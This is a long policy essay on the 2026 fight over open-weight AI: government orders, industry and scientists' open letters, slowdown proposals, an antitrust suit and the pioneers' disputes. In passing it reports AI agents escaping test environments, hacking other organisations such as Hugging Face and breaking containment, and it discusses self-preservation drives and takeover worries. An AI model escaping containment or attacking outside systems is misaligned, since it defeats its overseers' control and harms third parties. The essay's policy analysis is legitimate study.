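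He had started building one, Project Tapestry, with colleagues at the AI Alliance. Each country or institution trains a shared model on its own data and computers and sends its partners only the resulting numbers, so nobody has to hand over the data. The project is a response to the fact that most countries cannot afford to train a leading model alone, a cause of concentration that has nothing to do with anyone's warnings.

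The order probably helped his cause at least as much as the speech did, since a European hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to worry that Washington will cut off its access. The next speaker, Sergio Gago of the software company Cloudera, said that the loss of Fable and Mythos had made his remarks easier to write, because customers who thought they were buying a capability had discovered that they were only renting permission to use it. Within three days of the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) had proposed measures for "open European digital autonomy".

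### Lambert and Xu's fear

On 19 June, while the order was still in force, Lambert and Xu (2026) published *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. Nathan Lambert is the researcher who later asked whether he had been wrong about open models and cyberattacks, and Kevin Xu writes the technology newsletter Interconnected. They had offered the article to many media outlets, and all turned it down. They thought the order might be the "opening salvo" of more regulation and feared the government would go on to restrict open source, "inadvertently or intentionally".

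Most of their defence drew on the history of ordinary software. Students learn from open code, start-ups build on it for free, and Linux gave users an alternative to Windows. They wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to face the same competition and, like Ng, objected to Anthropic's limits on using Fable 5 to build rival models. They agreed that somebody should monitor the security of open models as they approached the frontier. On China, they argued that restrictions would hurt the many American start-ups that use Chinese models and push the rest of the world towards those models.

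They do not explain how an order about access to a closed service would lead to a ban on open weights. The demand for unbreakable safeguards was one possible route to a ban. A more direct one emerged in July, and it had more to do with rivalry with China than with fear of extinction.

### The open-weights letter

In mid-July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was nearly as capable as the best American models. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of copying Anthropic's leading model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese laboratories that publish their weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered putting several of these laboratories on its Entity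 List the year before. American companies would then have needed a licence to use their models.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The headline is stronger than the article. OpenAI, which had released an open model of its own, told Axios that progress in Chinese models was "not an argument against openness". It wanted a national framework for evaluating new models but did not say what that would involve for open ones. Sacks suggested that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. Supporters of open models worried that treating distillation as theft might lead the government to restrict models whose developers had never used it.

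That same week, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face.

The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared on Friday 24 July. The first version, NVIDIA's, has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. They make the familiar case that open weights widen access, promote competition and keep customers independent of any one supplier.

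The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions, as does the NTIA's decision not to restrict weights "at this time".

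The letter doesn't mention extinction or losing control of AI, and it names no scientist. The companies were responding to a government alarmed about hacking and China. Willison thought their concern was reasonable "given what happened to Claude Fable 5". Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, read the letter mainly as an attempt to prevent a crackdown after the Hugging Face break-in.

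OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, which left Anthropic as the only leading American laboratory to decline (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, whose report had led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 six weeks earlier.

Two of the main sellers of closed models signed the letter, which is some evidence against the claim that those sellers were jointly trying to outlaw open ones. The evidence is weak, because the letter does not require its signatories to give up anything, and a company can oppose a ban in public while asking for rules that would have a similar effect. OpenAI did not contradict itself by signing, since it had asked for evaluation, which the letter does not rule out. The details of the framework it wanted would reveal more about its intentions,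 but it had not supplied any.

### Anthropic's reply

On 27 July, Amodei published his reply to people who accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. He wrote that the company had never advocated such a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also made a good argument against the ban then under discussion, on American companies' use of Chinese models. He conceded that it would shield Anthropic from competition, but said criminals and hostile governments would go on using the models.

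Amodei instead proposed that America stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, and he pointed out that this danger hardly depends on whether the weights are public.

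Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He rejected what he took to be its claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. This reading is slightly unfair, because the signatories wrote only that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test models. But they gave no reason to think that what is true of software flaws is also true of viruses, Amodei's main example.

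Whether mandatory testing amounts to a ban depends partly on what happens to a model that fails, which Amodei did not say in his reply. In June, however, while protesting against Lutnick's order, Anthropic had repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Mandatory testing combined with that power would create something close to licensing for the most capable models. As under SB 1047, some of these models might pass as closed products but fail if their weights were to be released.

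Amodei could reply that this would be the right result if the tests were sound, and that he had left the question to evidence. He also mentioned research on training models in separate parts, which might make open weights safer. His denial is accurate as far as the public record goes, but an open developer can't tell from it whether next year's model would be legal.

### Why most safety groups stayed neutral

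In August, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger close to the AI safety movement, discussed this gap in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic, in speaking kindly of harmless models, invited readers "to draw the obvious conclusion".

Some supporters of open weights suspected that the safety movement was behind the talk of a ban. Alexander called that a reasonable inference, because anyone can retrain an open model to do harm, but said it was wrong. He said most safety organisations had remained "quietly neutral", and he knew of none that campaigned mainly on open weights, though he admitted he might have missed one. Hinton's personal call for restrictions doesn't contradict this, because Alexander was describing organisations.

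He gives only his own reasons, though others in the safety movement may share them. He thinks the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, so if an open model became capable of taking over, developers of closed models would have had half a year to notice the danger and prepare. He also thinks governments are far more willing to react to disasters than to prepare for them. He predicts that criminals will use open models for hacking before they can use them for anything worse, that the damage will run to billions of dollars, and that politicians will then ban the models without any help from the safety movement. In his view, demanding a ban before then would use up the movement's goodwill and fail anyway, because the companies opposing it are powerful and convinced that they are right.

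This is a bleak sort of neutrality, and open-source advocates may not find it reassuring. Alexander expects the ban they fear and merely declines to work for it. He does give them a chance of proving him wrong, partly because he thinks open weights could decide whether people in an AI economy are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". The plan also depends on a small disaster coming before a large one. He names the best objection himself: biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one in the interval between AI that helps a little and AI that helps enormously. (He ends his case by apologising in advance if his advice destroys the world.)

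Alexander also admits that a few safety groups have proposed policies under which open-weight AI could not exist. The groups treat this as "collateral damage" rather than an aim, and he thinks they should say so openly. This effect matters more to the charge against the warnings than whether anybody wants a ban, so open-source advocates don't have to prove that the groups are hostile to open weights.

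### American rules by December 2026

There is no public sign that any American rule had stopped developers from publishing weights, or the public from downloading them, by early December 2026. In July, the sanctions on Chinese laboratories had been threatened but not imposed. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and in October Meta released an open model but chose to keep its best one closed.

The June order offers little support for the charge when judged by the four questions used for the earlier cases. Bengio and especially Anthropic gave warnings, and officials appear to have relied on Anthropic's. But the order burdened only closed models, and it took effect but lasted less than three weeks. If anything, it gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open weights. The July letter was a response to possible restrictions, and the pressure for them came mostly from competition with China and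 the break-in at Hugging Face.

The order could still matter to open developers as a precedent. Mayer Brown warned that if the Commerce Department now regards AI models themselves as controlled technology, the consequences could reach far beyond one or two companies. Anthropic complied by turning off its servers and could turn them back on when the department reversed its decision. A developer that received such a letter before publishing a model's weights would have to keep them private, because it could not check the nationality of everyone who might later copy them. If the letter came even a day after publication, the developer could do almost nothing to comply.

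## Calls to halt or slow AI development, 2025 and 2026

Three prominent appeals about halting, slowing or containing AI appeared within a year. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence. Four days after technology companies published their July 2026 letter in defence of open weights, employees of several of those companies asked the American government to prepare for slowing AI down. In October 2026, some 400 scientists called for better containment of models that can carry out cyberattacks. Hinton and Bengio signed both October appeals. None of the three texts mentions open weights, so their effect on open developers would depend on how governments carried them out.

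### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) on 22 October. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. An accompanying paragraph explains that superintelligence would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

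The Future of Life Institute, which organised the superintelligence appeal, counted almost 65,000 signatures in its newsletter, including those of Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the best-known signatory first. Emad Mostaque, known for his company's open image generator, signed both this appeal and the earlier pause letter.

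Hinton did not sign the pause letter because he thought a pause was unrealistic. Two and a half years later, he endorsed a longer and stricter measure, a ban on superintelligence. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the ban was not a temporary pause. Hinton's two positions don't quite contradict each other, since the pause would have stopped work already under way, while the ban concerns machines that nobody has built. But several companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, and it's hard to see why they would give that up more readily than six months of training.

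The ban would not have affected any open model of 2025, because none came close to meeting the definition. If a model fell just short of it, a government could order the owner to stop training it if it were closed, but if the weights were public, anyone with enough computing power could continue the training. To enforce the ban effectively, a government would therefore have to prevent the publication of models that fell short of the definition by some margin, which the statement does not specify.

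The condition for lifting the ban would also give the pioneers unusual power. Nobody could plausibly claim a broad consensus while scientists as eminent as Hinton and Bengio had doubts, however confident LeCun was. Their warnings would affect how long the law lasted, as well as whether a legislature passed it.

### Pacing the Frontier

The employees' appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the full text. According to the appeal, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, each generation might arrive sooner than the last, and people might lose the ability to understand or control the results.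 Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore ask the United States to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace together.

The frontier AI developers urging international coordination are not asking anyone to slow down yet. They want the ability to do so if needed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

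Willison reports 1,324 signatories by 2 August. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 on a copy of the list from the first day, of whom 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz quotes a rough calculation that signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

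In 2023 the best-known warnings came from scientists, with company heads adding their names. This letter came from people whose employers sell AI, and many of them presumably own shares in those employers. They are therefore less independent than Hinton, but the letter isn't an obvious attempt at regulatory capture, since the tools they request would slow their own companies first. Not all the signatories opposed open release. John Schulman is chief scientist of Thinking Machines, which proposed widening access to weights in stages. OpenAI endorsed the letter and said it hoped to develop the tools "alongside other labs and the open-source community".

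The letter does not describe the tools. Mowshowitz passes on one idea from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction. Anyone with enough information about how a model ran can repeat its internal calculations exactly, so an inspector could in principle rerun a sample of a company's reported work to check that its chips had been doing what the company said. An open developer might find this easier than a closed one because it keeps less secret. Tim Fist, a policy researcher whose advice Mowshowitz also discusses, wanted to start with greater transparency, more expertise in government and stricter enforcement of controls on chip exports. Stricter enforcement of those controls would heavily affect China's open-weight developers.

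### The scientists' letter on containment

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), published on 13 October, has 420 signatories, many of them computer security specialists. David Lie of the University of Toronto, one of its drafters, told Nichols that they were concerned about models breaking containment during tests.

The letter makes three recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should contain these models securely, and at first keep them disconnected from the internet (airgapped) by default. An international body should then standardise containment methods that allow more access. Developers should have to report containment failures to this body, which would record them and eventually publish the record.

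The letter calls only for a body that sets standards and keeps records. Although it says that organisations "must" report failures, it does not propose licences. News reports made the proposal sound more forceful than it is. Nichols described the body as a regulator, and the headline of a Reuters report, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), described it as having enforcement powers.

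Even so, it bears more directly on open weights than the other two appeals. A developer who publishes a model that is good at hacking cannot keep it off the internet, because each user decides what to connect it to. The letter leaves unclear whether "deploying" includes publishing weights. If it does, the default would rule out open release of such models until the new body had approved something less strict. GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that alarmed Anthropic in September, would have been an obvious candidate for this restriction. If the recommendation covers only the organisation's own computers, it hardly affects open developers.

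Airgapping also gives open-weight models an advantage that the letter does not discuss. A university needs a model's weights to study it on a disconnected machine. Researchers can download an open model's weights at any time, but they need the owner's cooperation to get the weights of a closed one.

### LeCun in Seoul

LeCun did not sign the scientists' letter, although it partly accommodated his view. The letter said the incidents could be seen as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", a milder version of his complaint about "horribly designed" containment, but added that developers also needed to make models behave more predictably. Someone who thought the problem was purely bad engineering could still have supported most of the letter's proposals.

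The day before the letter appeared, LeCun spoke in Seoul. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and opposed calls to slow development. He said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no system with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and rule over people. In this account, he did not argue that a slowdown would hurt open source.

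This is a weak answer to the main worry in *Pacing the Frontier*. LeCun also repeated that current AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Those two subjects make up a good part of AI research, so his exception covers much of the work that the employees expected to be automated. Experiments and computing power may still limit the pace, however capable the software, but he is not reported as making that argument.

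He added that language models can be fine-tuned not to give dangerous answers. In New York that June, he had called them "intrinsically unsafe", a description that better fits open-weight models.

LeCun also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Jets are very safe, but a regulator must approve each design before an airline may carry passengers in it. LeCun accepts safety rules for products, so the comparison is consistent with his views on research. It fits poorly with open release, because a model that anyone can download has reached the public, just as an airliner in service has.

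Other critics objected to any preparation for a slowdown. Mowshowitz, who supports the employees' letter, complains that some people warned of "international tyranny" or attributed the whole effort to profit or delusion. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, called the letter progress but "a far cry from real candor" about the danger.

### What a slowdown would do to open developers

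Open developers have reason to fear fixed costs. If everyone training a model above some size had to spend $20 million a year on auditors, secure test facilities and reports, a closed company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of it, while an open developer with $100 million would spend 20%. The open developer could not easily raise its prices, because competitors can run the same weights and charge less.

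Control over computing power is a further worry. Large data centres are few and hard to hide, so a government that wants to set the pace of AI would probably monitor or ration their use. Companies that own data centres would negotiate with the government directly, while a developer that rents computing power might need permission from both the government and a competitor. The reasoning behind a slowdown could also extend beyond models. If a model is too dangerous to publish, someone will argue the same about the software used to train it, and then about the tools used to write that software.

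A slowdown could widen or narrow the gap between open and closed models, depending on whom it slows. If the best open models are four months behind and a rule halves everyone's rate of progress, open developers would need eight months to reach the closed models' current level. If the rule instead stops only the leaders for six months, open developers would catch up after four.

A rule that covered only the largest training runs would spare most open developers, along with the universities and start-ups that adapt their models. Fist recommended focusing on frontier development and on serious, irreversible harms. *Pacing the Frontier* is narrower still, since it concerns only the automation of AI research.

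This protection is weakest for the open developers who matter most to the competition with closed models. Kimi K3 has roughly matched the best closed models, so a rule for frontier models might well cover its successor. If a government halted the leading developers for safety reasons and open developers then caught up, it would be very unlikely to let them publish weights that others could train further. A slowdown could therefore help open developers commercially, but only until the government barred them from releasing their best models.

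The company heads' proposals raise this problem more directly than the employees' letter does. According to 张 (2026), in *模型失控引发监管讨论升级，超千名从业者联名签署公开信*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted frontier companies to submit models voluntarily for review in the 30 days before release, with mandatory approval to follow. Amodei wanted an agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, that could block a release. Both proposals would amount to licensing for the most capable models.

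### The antitrust suit

Geoff Penington, who signed the employees' letter, said that coordinating a slowdown raises "a host of eg antitrust issues". Seven weeks later, on 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), reported their claim that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Under this theory, if rival companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money, much as they would if the companies had agreed on prices.

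To win such a case in America, plaintiffs ordinarily have to show that the companies agreed, that the agreement unreasonably restrained competition, and that it harmed the plaintiffs themselves. An agreement looks hard to prove from speeches. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, similar behavior by competitors is not enough, because they may have reacted separately to the same events. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident had shaken him and led OpenAI to pause its training. He could plausibly have changed his mind for that reason, without consulting anybody.

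The employees' letter doesn't show that there was an agreement either. It did not ask for a change of pace, and its signatories do not match the defendants. The subscribers sued SpaceX's AI business, which Mowshowitz noted was conspicuously missing from the signatories, but they did not sue Meta, whose chief scientist had signed.

American law also protects companies that jointly lobby the government. In 1961 the Supreme Court decided that railroads had not broken antitrust law by campaigning for rules that would hurt trucking companies, even though they intended that harm and had hidden behind supposedly independent groups. In Yandle's terms, the railroads were bootleggers who had recruited their own Baptists. By the same reasoning, *Pacing the Frontier* is probably lawful whatever its signatories' motives, because it is addressed to the government.

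A private arrangement between the companies would be much riskier. 张 reports that Schulman hoped the laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government stepped in. Two weeks before the suit, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the same thing in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts to set the pace were probably "the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". But legislators' encouragement does not give the companies a legal exemption, and a safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. This explains why Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety. According to the Associated Press, Altman said that safety work need not wait for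 a waiver.

By early December, eleven weeks had passed since the suit was filed. In most antitrust cases, the judge has not yet decided by then whether the case can go ahead.

Hinton and Bengio face little risk from antitrust law, which restrains competing businesses. A professor who calls for a ban has no product to hold back. The subscribers' complaint also differs from LeCun's. They object that closed models might improve too slowly, but a slowdown would, if anything, help open developers catch up.

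### The White House accord

On 14 September, eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Fifteen days later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed an accord with him that committed them to voluntary safety measures. The accord had no formal means of enforcement, according to the Reuters report on the scientists' letter.

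On 4 October Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so an official who read the 2025 statement that way would think that Hinton wanted to ban all AI. In November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China. But later that month he told foreign leaders that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", so the change was mainly one of tone.

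The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These measures concern how companies check their own work. They don't restrict the publication of weights, and Nvidia and Meta, two early signatories of the open-weights letter, both joined the accord. Open developers outside the six have made no such commitments. The indirect effect could be larger if courts compare developers with one another, as SB 1047 would have required. If all the large companies employ outside auditors, a small open developer without one may look negligent after an accident, even though no law required an audit.

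### Letters or incidents

The accord came two weeks before the scientists' letter, so the letter cannot have produced it. Most of the other official steps that autumn also came before the letter. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international board to regulate the testing and release of models, Nichols reports. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told Reuters the Friday before that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Two days before the letter, the Trump administration stopped blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

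The incidents are a better explanation. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google followed OpenAI in disclosing that their models had hacked other organisations, and that such cases helped to fuel public alarm. The state legislators called the models' behaviour a "warning shot". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, an advocacy group had already used the same phrase when it urged Washington to act. But Trump still talked of a hoax in September, after the incidents, and the public record does not show what changed in the following two weeks.

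The incidents also prompted the letters, so it is easy to overestimate the letters' influence. Officials may seem to be responding to the scientists when both are reacting to the same break-in.

Letters can still make it easier for officials to do what they were already considering. A reader who occasionally talks to policymakers commented under Mowshowitz's post that credible public signals "give them cover" to take a wider variety of actions. The commenter meant this as praise, but Andreessen had accused the Baptists of providing nearly the same thing. World leaders at the United Nations called for a slower race that September. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the call but added that the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

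### The four questions

Pioneers issued two of the three appeals, and employees of AI companies issued the other. There is little sign that officials relied on any of them. The legislators who wrote in September based their case on the summer's incidents, and the accord preceded the scientists' letter.

No government has adopted the ban on superintelligence or set up the body that the scientists wanted. If one did, the texts would leave room for serious restrictions on open release, mainly through the ban and the default of airgapping. The texts could have reduced that risk by specifying how open models should be treated. The accord took effect, but only as a set of promises by six companies. The standards due in January will give open developers their first look at what those companies consider normal precautions.

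## How friendship, employers and reputation shape the dispute

An open letter gets attention largely because of who signed it. Few legislators can judge for themselves whether an AI system might escape human control, so they look at how famous the scientists are, how many colleagues agree with them and who pays them, all of which can mislead.

### The "godfather" label

Journalists, politicians and companies often call Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the godfathers of AI. In his published conversation with LeCun, Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, introduces him as "one of the godfathers" of modern AI. The title fairly describes the three men's research. But the dispute over open release also depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a published model, and on how companies would respond to a liability rule. A lifetime of training neural networks helps a little with the question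 about attackers but hardly at all with the one about liability.

Expertise in machine learning may not even make someone an expert on how AI could escape control. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He asked how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself. Some 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract states that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the paper's table.) However, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, so the gap in understanding is smaller than those figures suggest, and many respondents evidently accepted the conclusion without knowing the term.

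Scientists' fame also competes with the status of technology executives for influence on policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in early 2024 with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In seven interviews, the experts were concerned about the influence of status on policy, mostly that of executives. One said that officials wanted to be near "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as "old" and praise "the builders" instead. By that standard, Hinton's long career would count against him, and LeCun would qualify as a builder because he now runs a company.

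### What a signature means

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper written for a course at MIT, reports the reasons early signatories gave for signing the 2023 pause letter. Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect an apocalypse. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one person hadn't read the whole letter. The signatories put their names to it because they wanted regulators and the public to pay attention, or because they thought it might help companies that wanted to be cautious. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, said it gave such companies "some cover".

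The sample is small, it leans towards MIT, and people with doubts may have been more eager to talk. Still, it shows how much disagreement a list of signatories can hide. When legislative analysts in California quoted the letter a year later to explain why SB 1047 was urgent, they could not tell from the list that Vardi rejected most of the text.

Signing a letter one only half believes is not dishonest. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, told Struckman and Kupiec that "obviously you don't agree with everything", and that he had weighed the letter up and found it close enough to his views. The supporters of Mozilla's statement on openness presumably did the same. But it is misleading to treat the number of signatures as a measure of belief.

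A list of signatories also leaves out everyone who declined to sign. Pollsters have since asked people whether they agree with the sentence from the 2023 extinction statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed, and a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

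### What AI researchers believe

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of the profession in 2023, with 2,778 AI researchers. In one question, they asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, across the survey's different questions about extinction, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad.

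The mean (16%) is about three times the median (5%) because a minority gave very high answers. A group in which 80 people said 5% and 20 said 61% would produce the same mean and median. Campaigners can therefore quote 16% and sceptics 5% without misreporting the survey.

Neither Hinton nor LeCun is typical of these researchers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Hinton's own estimate at about 50% and LeCun's at 0%, using a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. In 2023 LeCun claimed that very few academics believed in the doomsday scenarios. He was right if he meant that few expect them to happen, but wrong if he meant that few take them seriously, since more than a third of the researchers put the risk higher than people would accept when flying.

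The survey predates the escapes of AI agents from test environments in 2026, which may have changed some minds. But researchers still rely on it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares AI models' answers to the same question with the answers from 2023.

Researchers' views on open release matter more to this dispute, but they are harder to find out. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may think that open weights raise it, or that they lower it by letting more people study the models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) mentions a poll of AI experts on whether to ban future open-source models that can help create weapons of mass destruction. The experts were split, even though the wording strongly encourages a yes. *AI Model Registries* (2024), which favours stricter rules for open models, also concedes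 that neither experts nor the public agree on whether open models should be regulated more or less heavily than closed ones.

Field investigated why experts disagree about the danger itself and found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others saw it as an agent that might acquire drives of its own. Those who knew the safety literature better were less likely to hold the tool view. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

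Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. Only about a tenth of the people he emailed replied, and his sample included at most ten safety researchers, mainly from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study.

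LeCun knows the arguments he rejects. In 2019 he argued with Russell and Bengio on Facebook about self-preservation in machines, years before most legislators had heard of the idea, and was not persuaded.

### Arguments on X

Much of the pioneers' dispute has taken place on social media, where jokes spread more widely than qualifications. More people remember Hinton's joking proposal to open-source nuclear weapons than LeCun's long explanation, from the same week in 2023, of how concentrated AI could harm democracy.

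A post can also start an argument over a finding that both sides accept. In April 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments showing that news about extinction does not make people care less about AI's present harms, which removed a common complaint against people who warn of extinction. But when Hoes announced the finding on X, she wrote that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post by someone who takes the danger seriously, called her wording "beyond obnoxious" but accepted the finding.

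Labels have a similar effect. Field notes that people in online debates call each other "doomers" and "accelerationists". LeCun has coined his own label, "LLM pilled", for people who expect larger language models to lead to superintelligence. He used it at VivaTech in June 2026, where he also said they had been hypnotised, according to French Tech Journal. The joke suggests that his opponents have stopped thinking and so don't need to be answered.

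Mistaken or outdated claims about a law can spread in the same places. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models themselves. Its members saw regulation as a threat to openness and cited SB 1047's "kill switch" as an example of a requirement that open-source developers could not meet. That objection, like Li's, fits the bill's early drafts but not its final text.

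### Old friends

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have known each other for more than thirty years. LeCun worked under Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s, and Bengio joined LeCun's group at Bell Labs a few years later. In 2025, after they had fallen out over policy, the three shared the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering with four others, including Fei-Fei Li and Nvidia's Bill Dally.

Friendship seems to affect how LeCun explains a disagreement. He treats Bengio, whom he still calls a dear friend, as mistaken, but treats Dario Amodei as a schemer or a fanatic. In November 2026 he attributed Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony to a wish to control AI, although Bengio had gone further than Amodei at the same hearing.

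LeCun could defend treating Amodei more harshly than Bengio, because Amodei sells closed models and Bengio does not. But LeCun has also been gentle with people who have commercial interests. He left Meta after it drew his laboratory into short-term work and some people there talked of restricting publications, yet he says he is still on good terms with Mark Zuckerberg. Meta has since kept its best model closed. LeCun would probably have criticized Amodei more harshly for doing the same things.

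### Whether AI needs goals

LeCun and Bengio make more progress when they discuss how to build AI systems. In February 2026 they argued over whether AI needs goals, which matters because most stories about losing control of AI begin with a system that pursues the wrong goal too well.

LeCun thinks a useful system must have goals. In his conversation with Manyika, he describes a "world model" that predicts what will follow from each possible action. Given a target, the system searches for the sequence of actions that should reach it. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without having goals.

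Suppose a hospital wants help with ordering medicines. LeCun's system would predict the results of thousands of possible orders and choose the cheapest one that keeps the shelves full, within limits that people set. Bengio's would answer questions, such as how likely the hospital is to run out of insulin by Friday if it orders 400 boxes, and leave the choice to the pharmacist. Both designs depend on a component that predicts consequences and has no aims. Bengio would also use his predictor to check the actions of other AI systems and block any that were too likely to cause harm, which is close to LeCun's idea of guardrails.

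LeCun and Bengio still disagree about whether written limits can keep a system's search for plans safe. A system that examines thousands of plans may find one that satisfies every limit but is still terrible, such as keeping one hospital's shelves full by cancelling another's deliveries. LeCun believes that engineers can specify the limits well enough and improve them with experience. Bengio doubts that this will work for systems much cleverer than the people who write the limits. This disagreement is narrower than the one about whether extinction is preposterous, and engineers could test parts of it on small systems.

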